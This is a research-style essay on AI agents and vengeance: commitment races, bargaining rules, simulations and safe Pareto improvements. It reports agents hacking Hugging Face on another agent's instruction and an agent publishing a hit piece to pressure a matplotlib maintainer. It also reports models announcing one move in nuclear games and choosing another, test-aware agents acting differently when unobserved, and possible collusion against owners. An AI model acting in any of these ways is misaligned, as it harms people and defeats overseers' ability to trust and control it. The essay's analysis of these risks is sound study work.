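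An agent's aims can also change without anyone editing it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Levine notes that hundreds of them got the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, not from a human. If a message can give an agent a new goal, another message might lead it to give up revenge.

Harsher revenge can make up for some of this uncertainty. Suppose Player 2 thinks there is an even chance that the agent's disposition will be gone by the time it would retaliate. Revenge then has to take 2 from him instead of 1, and the agent loses 1 instead of 0.5 by carrying it out. The agent retaliates only half as often, so it still averages 0.83. But deleting the disposition after a betrayal now avoids a loss of 1 instead of 0.5, so it is harder to believe that the agent or its owner will keep it.

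### What verification would have to show

An inspector who wants to know whether an agent would retaliate first has to establish that the program he has read is the one that will act. Software is easy to copy, so an owner could show him a vengeful version and run one that wouldn't retaliate. Even if the inspector compares two files and proves they are identical, he still doesn't know whether either of them is running.

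He also has to know that nobody will change the program while it might still need to retaliate. And the agent must still be able to retaliate, because an owner who can't edit it might be able to cut off its money or shut it down.

Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can always switch to a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player. They prove that the stable outcomes in which neither player randomizes are then exactly those of the ordinary game without readable programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Publishing a vengeful program therefore adds nothing unless the other player can detect substitutions.

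Testing the agent without reading its code has a similar weakness. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent that can tell tests from real situations can behave well on every test and differently everywhere else. To test for vengefulness, the inspector would have to stage a betrayal convincing enough to fool the agent.

A company that publishes its AI system's principles only partly shows outsiders how the system will make decisions. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which describes in detail the "constitution" meant to guide its AI system, Claude. Outsiders would find it harder to check that the constitution governs every important decision, and letting them check might require Anthropic to reveal trade secrets.

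### What happens when agents can rewrite their own principles

Chassang also simulated agents whose principles are visible but not permanent. The agents run 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. Each round, every barley farm meets a hops farm, and they can make beer only if both agree to trade. Each farm then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Farms that invest more win more of the 40 farms that change hands each round, and those farms then adopt the winner's principles.

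Every farm has a short written constitution, which its trading partner can see before deciding whether to trade. After each round, a language model revises the constitution based on what happened, with a 25 percent chance of also rewriting one principle from scratch. Giving beer to humans slows a farm's growth, so selfish farms have an advantage unless others refuse to trade with them.

Chassang started populations with four different constitutions and ran each ten times for 100 rounds. The altruists gave at least half of their beer to humans and traded with anyone. The simple enforcers gave at least half too, but refused partners who wouldn't commit to giving 40 percent. The strict enforcers also refused partners who weren't equally choosy about their own partners. The pragmatic enforcers applied all these restrictions only if farms had given more than 40 percent on average in the previous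 round, and gave less themselves when their partner was selfish.

| Starting constitution | Beer given to humans | Share of all beer | Successful trades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altruist | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Simple enforcer | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Strict enforcer | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

Under simple enforcement in Chassang's mathematical model, a farm can stop screening its partners and lose nothing if nobody checks whether it screens. Once enough farms have stopped, selfish ones can trade freely. Strict enforcers prevent this by refusing to trade with any farm whose constitution is weaker than theirs in any respect.

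But strict enforcers do badly once they lose their majority. Let *u* be the selfish share of the population and *s* the share of beer that enforcers give away. Selfish farms can trade only with one another, so they earn *u* on average. Enforcers also trade only among themselves and keep 1 − *s* of what they make, so they have (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*) to invest. They grow faster only if

*u* < (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*).

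If enforcers give away half, they lose once selfish agents make up more than a third of the population. Rare mutations will eventually produce that many selfish agents by chance. Enforcers would have a much harder time coming back, because the first few would find hardly anyone to trade with. Even in a population of ten, if mutations were very rare and equally likely in both directions, enforcers would be in control only about 0.2 percent of the time.

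Pragmatic enforcers avoid this trap. In the mathematical model, they trade with everyone and give nothing away while they are in the minority. Once they have a majority, they refuse selfish partners, but they give to humans only when that majority is large enough to sustain it (at least two thirds if they eventually give half). When mutations are very rare, a population with only pragmatic and selfish farms is entirely pragmatic at least half the time.

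The simulated agents did less well than this. Giving stayed higher under the pragmatic constitution than under the others throughout, but it still declined, and the advantage in total beer given to humans was only borderline significant. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, produced a similar ranking. Chassang chose high rates of turnover and rewriting to speed up the simulations, so real agents might drift more slowly. But even though the model was instructed to preserve existing principles when revising a constitution, commitments to humans weakened as growth goals and facts about seeds displaced them. Farms kept refusing many trades as punishment even after they had largely stopped giving, which was the norm the punishment was meant to protect.

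The simulation doesn't test revenge, because farms enforce their principles by refusing to trade, not by inflicting harm, and they refuse because of what a partner's constitution says, before the partner has done anything to them. The mathematical model also leaves out deterrence. Selfish farms never change their behavior to avoid punishment, and only grow more slowly if enough others avoid them. Strict enforcers also lose something every time they meet a selfish farm, whereas a visibly vengeful agent in the trust game loses only after a betrayal, so being in the minority would hurt the vengeful agent much less. But the simulation is good evidence that visible principles may not last if agents keep revising them to be more successful.

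### Developers and outside enforcement

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that training AI systems in competitive settings could select for vengefulness, as evolution plausibly did in humans. Unlike evolution, developers can inspect what training produces and change it. Chassang notes that whether others can see an AI system's preferences is also a design choice, not a biological constraint.

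Developers may still choose vengeance if customers want it. *An Economy of AI Agents* predicts that market forces will drive the design of agents. A company that keeps losing money to cheats would have reason to prefer an agent that earns 0.83 per encounter to one that makes a small loss. It would care less about harm to other people's agents, so competition alone won't necessarily produce the mildest form of vengefulness, particularly if inspection is poor and a stronger temper is easier to notice.

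Making agents easier for one another to read also has a drawback. Levine warns that agents that can read one another may collude against the people they work for, in ways those people can't detect. Duclaux and colleagues likewise treat cooperation between programs as a danger when one AI system is supposed to check another. A developer worried about this may keep agents from reading one another, and a vengeful disposition would then deter much less.

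An outside enforcer could make vengeance unnecessary. Suppose Player 2 leaves a deposit of 1 with an online marketplace, which gives it to Player 1 if he betrays her. Betrayal then gains him nothing, and she averages 0.90 even with no taste for revenge. With the mildest revenge she could average only 0.83, because revenge adds to the losses from accidents, while the deposit compensates her for them. Player 2 averages 0.95 either way.

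The marketplace has to be able to tell who betrayed whom, even though Player 1 now has a reason to make false claims. Both sides also have to accept its authority. Agents working for hostile governments or in illegal trades may have no marketplace that both would trust with a deposit, so they could still gain from being known to retaliate.

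## Whether AI agents would fall into the same cycles of retaliation

If a reputation for retaliating benefits one AI agent, the agents it deals with will benefit from having one too. Two such agents could work together for years until a single mistake started them retaliating against each other. Among people, quarrels like this escalate because the two sides measure harm differently, mistake accidents for attacks, disagree about what counts as an offense, and have no judge they both trust.

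### Which human causes carry over

Software can avoid some of the biases in measuring harm. People who try to return a push with equal force press too hard, but an agent that reads its losses from an account can answer a $40 loss with one of exactly $40. Many harms have no price, though. An agent built on a language model learned to describe insults and broken promises from text that people wrote, so it may have picked up the magnitude gap, in which victims rate a harm as more serious than perpetrators do. It may also receive only its owner's version of events.

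Mistaken attribution is harder to avoid. When a payment fails to arrive, an agent may not know whether the other agent cheated or a server crashed. If each agent copies the other's last move, one false alarm can keep them retaliating, as it did Ruth and Sam. Forgiving some defections would help here too. But Ruth and Sam could talk after a few bad rounds, whereas two trading agents might retaliate thousands of times before either owner looked at the accounts. An agent could show its records to prove that its mistake was honest, but only if a cheat couldn't forge the same records.

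When two owners, such as hostile governments, trust no common judge, their agents probably won't have one either. Disagreement about what counts as an offense could be worse among agents than among people, because an agent might bind itself to one standard long before it meets anyone who holds another.

### Commitment races

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees him do it and can still steer. A commitment race is a similar contest, in which each side gains by committing before the other does, even if it hasn't yet thought the matter through.

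In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that agents who care only about the consequences of their actions are prone to commitment races. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats, however those threats arose, unless they are worried enough about their reputation. Suppose two of them can share gains of 10. If one irrevocably claims 9 and the other finds out before making its own claim, the second can take 1 or nothing, so it takes 1. The outcome depends on which agent learns of the other's commitment before choosing, not on which acts earlier by the clock.

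An agent can protect itself by committing in advance to punish anyone who demands too much, which amounts to making itself vengeful. But agents that do this need to agree on how much is too much. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

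Both solutions are standard rules for dividing gains. Suppose Agent 1 gets *u*₁ and Agent 2 gets *u*₂, where the two amounts can add up to at most 10 and *u*₂ can't exceed 5. If the agents fail to agree, both get nothing. The Nash solution is the division that makes the product of the two amounts largest, which is (5, 5). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. Agent 1 could get at most 10 and Agent 2 at most 5, so Agent 1 gets twice as much as Agent 2, and the solution is about (6.67, 3.33).

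If Agent 1 follows Kalai and Smorodinsky, it claims 6.67. If Agent 2 follows Nash, it claims 5. These claims add up to 11.67, but only 10 is available. By each agent's rule, the other is claiming 1.67 too much, and each has committed to punishing that. If their punishments destroy everything, they lose 10 in a dispute over 1.67, although neither has cheated, measured anything wrongly or mistaken an accident for an attack. If they swapped rules, Agent 1 would claim 5 and Agent 2 would claim 3.33, so they would have no dispute. They therefore clash only if each follows the rule that favors it, but that is what one would expect of agents designed to do well for their owners.

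A cautious agent would often claim less. Agent 1 is sure to get 5 if it claims 5, because Agent 2 never claims more than that. Claiming 6.67 gets it either 6.67 or nothing, so the larger claim is worth it only if Agent 1 is more than 75 percent sure that Agent 2 will accept 3.33. Agent 1 could become that sure by committing first and making certain that Agent 2 finds out in time, but that starts the race again.

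### Objections to the argument

One objection is that intelligent agents would see the disaster coming and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that each agent can gain by binding itself while the others are still thinking, even though all of them would benefit from thinking longer. They may therefore commit themselves before they are wise enough to do it well.

Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats, so AIs might not either. Kokotajlo thinks this is partly because people are bad at binding themselves. A friend of his used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't have made herself do it. An AI could commit itself to that sort of threat by changing its code. He adds that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than people, and that people do make brutal threats where nobody is in charge.

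An AI foolish enough to rush into a commitment might also be too incompetent to do much harm, because it would fall for many other bad arguments for haste. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it. He says he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and his reply to the first objection depends on how long agents would wait before committing, which he doesn't model.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that agents don't need to hurry to commit. An agent can't be bullied if it refuses to find out what the other has committed to until it has made its own commitment. Both might still claim too much, so the post proposes graded punishment. Each agent leaves the other no more than what remains after its own claim, and destroys another half unit of the other's gains for every unit by which its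 own final share falls short of that claim. In the post's example, two agents who each claim 51 percent of a pie end up with 47 percent each.

The same rule would help the agents who claim 6.67 and 5. Their final gains would satisfy

*u*₁ = 5 − ½(5 − *u*₂) and *u*₂ = 3.33 − ½(6.67 − *u*₁),

which gives Agent 1 about 3.33 and Agent 2 about 1.67. They lose half of the possible gains instead of all of them. But the losses grow quickly as claims increase. Two agents who each claimed 60 percent of a pie would end up with only 20 percent each.

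The post's author later found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could do better by making an exception for rivals who bound themselves without knowing about the exception, since giving in to them is better than fighting. But if agents make this exception, a rival that thoughtlessly commits to an extreme demand will win, which restarts the race. A commenter had already given a different reason to expect fair outcomes, arguing that refusing an unfair demand punishes the earlier decision to become unyielding and so discourages others from making it. This has the same weakness as the argument for revenge, because refusing helps only if others can foresee it. After finding the flaw, the author thought the commenter's account might be better but wasn't sure.

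### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move and announced what it intended to do. Each then secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the action didn't have to match the announcement.

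Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced nearly three quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude was reliable when little was at stake, but 70 percent of the time in the middle range of the list, it went further than it had announced.

Threats usually failed to make the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear actions, which included threats and alerts as well as strikes. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing.

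Payne also built in accidents. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent action, and only that model knew. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games, and opponents couldn't tell them from deliberate attacks. Some models planned to exploit the misunderstanding. Gemini, for example, wrote that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and that it would use this to secure its gains. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident turned a lesser step by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

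In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signaled restraint and acted with restraint. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four games against other models. The commitment theory predicts that a reputation for meekness will invite attack in this way, though four games is a small sample. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won six of eight games, partly because its opponents still expected restraint.

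The games are weaker evidence about revenge. Holding territory brought a side closer to victory, so a model might have escalated or refused to concede only to win. The instructions also gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable and tolerant of risk. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate their effect from the rest of the story. Believable threats had no consistent effect. Both sides were credible to each other when Claude played itself, and they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. The two sides were also credible when GPT-5.2 played itself, but they never went beyond nuclear posturing in 40 turns.

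### Hostile posts among AI agents

Agents also quarrel on Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents can post. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 148,000 agents during the site's first month, from late January to the end of February 2026. The agents wrote fewer hostile comments than people do on Reddit, a similar site. Most hostile comments got no reply, and most replies to the rest were neutral.

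This apparent forbearance may only reflect how seldom the agents replied to anything. Nearly two thirds of posts got no comments, and only 0.5 percent of conversations got as far as a reply to a reply. Showing that agents avoid quarrels would require comparing how often they answer hostile and friendly comments.

Hostility did seem to spread once it appeared. After a hostile post, 13.7 percent of the comments were hostile, compared with 3.6 percent after other posts. After a hostile early comment, the figure was 25.9 percent, compared with 11.1 percent otherwise. But some subjects may make everyone hostile, so the first remark didn't necessarily cause the later ones. A language model classified which posts were hostile, and its classifications may have been biased. Feng and colleagues also cite a study by Li that found humans had started many of the site's viral events.

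The agents also objected when others broke a community's norms. On February 9, messages from a token-trading scheme made up 96 percent of all new posts. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the scheme in unrelated communities, and 34 percent of these were complaints. Complaining is a mild form of punishment, and some of the complaints came from communities that the messages hadn't reached, so an agent doesn't have to be a victim to take part in punishing.

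### An agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent retaliated against Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib, after he rejected a change it had submitted. He rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new code. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then published a personal attack on him to shame him into accepting the change. Willison (2026) reported that the agent had replied to the rejection with a link to the attack, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

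The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives each agent a "soul" file, which describes its personality and which the agent can edit. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment," according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

Weiss (2026) interviewed Shambaugh a few weeks later for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. Shambaugh said the agent had been active for 59 hours without a break, so nobody could have steered it the whole time. However, the attack took only an hour or two of that time, and someone could have steered that part. The operator denies telling the agent to write the attack, and Shambaugh thinks the denial is more likely true than not.

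The retaliation didn't work. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, but matplotlib never accepted the code, and Shambaugh told Weiss that he was more excited about volunteering than before. But he had little chance of striking back. To find the operator, he would have needed a court order forcing GitHub, which hosts the project's code, to hand over an email address, and then he would have had to trace its owner. Someone who can send an anonymous agent to take revenge has little reason to fear revenge in return, so *R*, the avenger's own loss, may be close to zero.

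### Imitation or disposition

Shambaugh thinks the agent was playing a role. Its soul file contained instructions to have strong opinions and stand up for itself, and the internet is full of people with that attitude who lash out when someone rejects their work. A language model trained on such text could produce the same behavior without any lasting desire for revenge.

An agent with a stable disposition should make the same choice when someone rewords the question or asks it again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis scenario, or simply rerunning it, changed models' decisions. It also cites a finding by Touchent that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. An agent's written personality doesn't reliably predict its behavior either. Feng and colleagues found that only about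 6 percent of agents' posts on Moltbook clearly matched the interests in their self-descriptions, and the match weakened over the first week.

Some tendencies do persist across settings. Payne describes an earlier study with Alloui-Cros that covered almost 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those who defected, while OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when this hurt them. He sees a similar contrast in the nuclear games, although they used newer models. So these models probably do differ in temperament, but context can easily override the differences.

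An AI agent that imitates anger can start a quarrel as easily as a truly vengeful one. But its anger deters less, because an opponent who knows that different wording might change its response can't be sure it will retaliate. The agent could suffer the losses of a vengeful disposition without getting much protection from it.

### Making failed bargaining less destructive

Agents could agree beforehand to do less damage if they end up bound to incompatible demands. Such agreements are called safe Pareto improvements, an idea that Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds whatever strategies the parties would otherwise have used. The parties don't have to agree on what would be fair, and each can keep making the same demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict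 between powerful AIs, published a research agenda on these agreements in April 2026.

One example is a surrogate goal. Suppose a rival threatens to burn down a company's warehouse unless the company's AI agent pays him. The agent could adopt a policy of responding to threats against an old shed exactly as it would to threats against the warehouse. If the shed is slightly easier to burn, the rival will threaten the shed instead. He gets paid as often as before, but when the agent refuses to pay, the company loses only the shed.

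Another example is a renegotiation program, which bargains as its owner would have bargained without it. If the talks fail and the other side also has a renegotiation program, each proposes a less destructive outcome, and they accept it if their proposals match. In the agenda's example, two AIs demand 50 and 80 percent of the influence over a successor's values, and one of them would trigger a doomsday device if the talks failed. With renegotiation programs, both still try to seize control, but neither triggers the device.

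The agenda cites a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues, which gives conditions under which each agent would choose an arrangement that leaves it no worse off than if it had given in completely. In the earlier example, Agent 1 would get 5 by giving in and Agent 2 would get 3.33. Such an arrangement would preserve most of the gains:

| What happens when the agents claim 6.67 and 5 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
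| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They destroy everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| They use graded punishment | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 |
| Each gets what it would have had by giving in | 5 | 3.33 | 8.33 |

The agents still have to choose the same arrangement. In the last row, 1.67 is left over, and each agent might propose an arrangement that gives it more of that amount.

Making a clash less harmful can also encourage larger demands. When a clash would leave Agent 1 with nothing, it should claim 6.67 only if it is more than 75 percent sure that Agent 2 will accept. If a clash would leave it with 5, it has nothing to lose by claiming 6.67. Agent 2 may therefore refuse to take part unless it knows that Agent 1 would have made the same demand without the arrangement. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers the exact condition Agent 2 should set an open question.

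Developers could also rule out these arrangements by accident. For example, if an AI may never change its values without human approval, and a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments, so agents that rush into commitments could lose the chance to limit the damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it isn't confident enough to leave the matter to them. In its experience, current models mostly reason poorly about the idea.

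These arrangements would also suit some retaliators better than others. An agent that carries out threats only to keep them believable may be content to burn a shed instead of a warehouse, but one that wants the offender to suffer would count this as a loss and might reject it. Yet that agent's desire for retribution makes its threats easier to believe.
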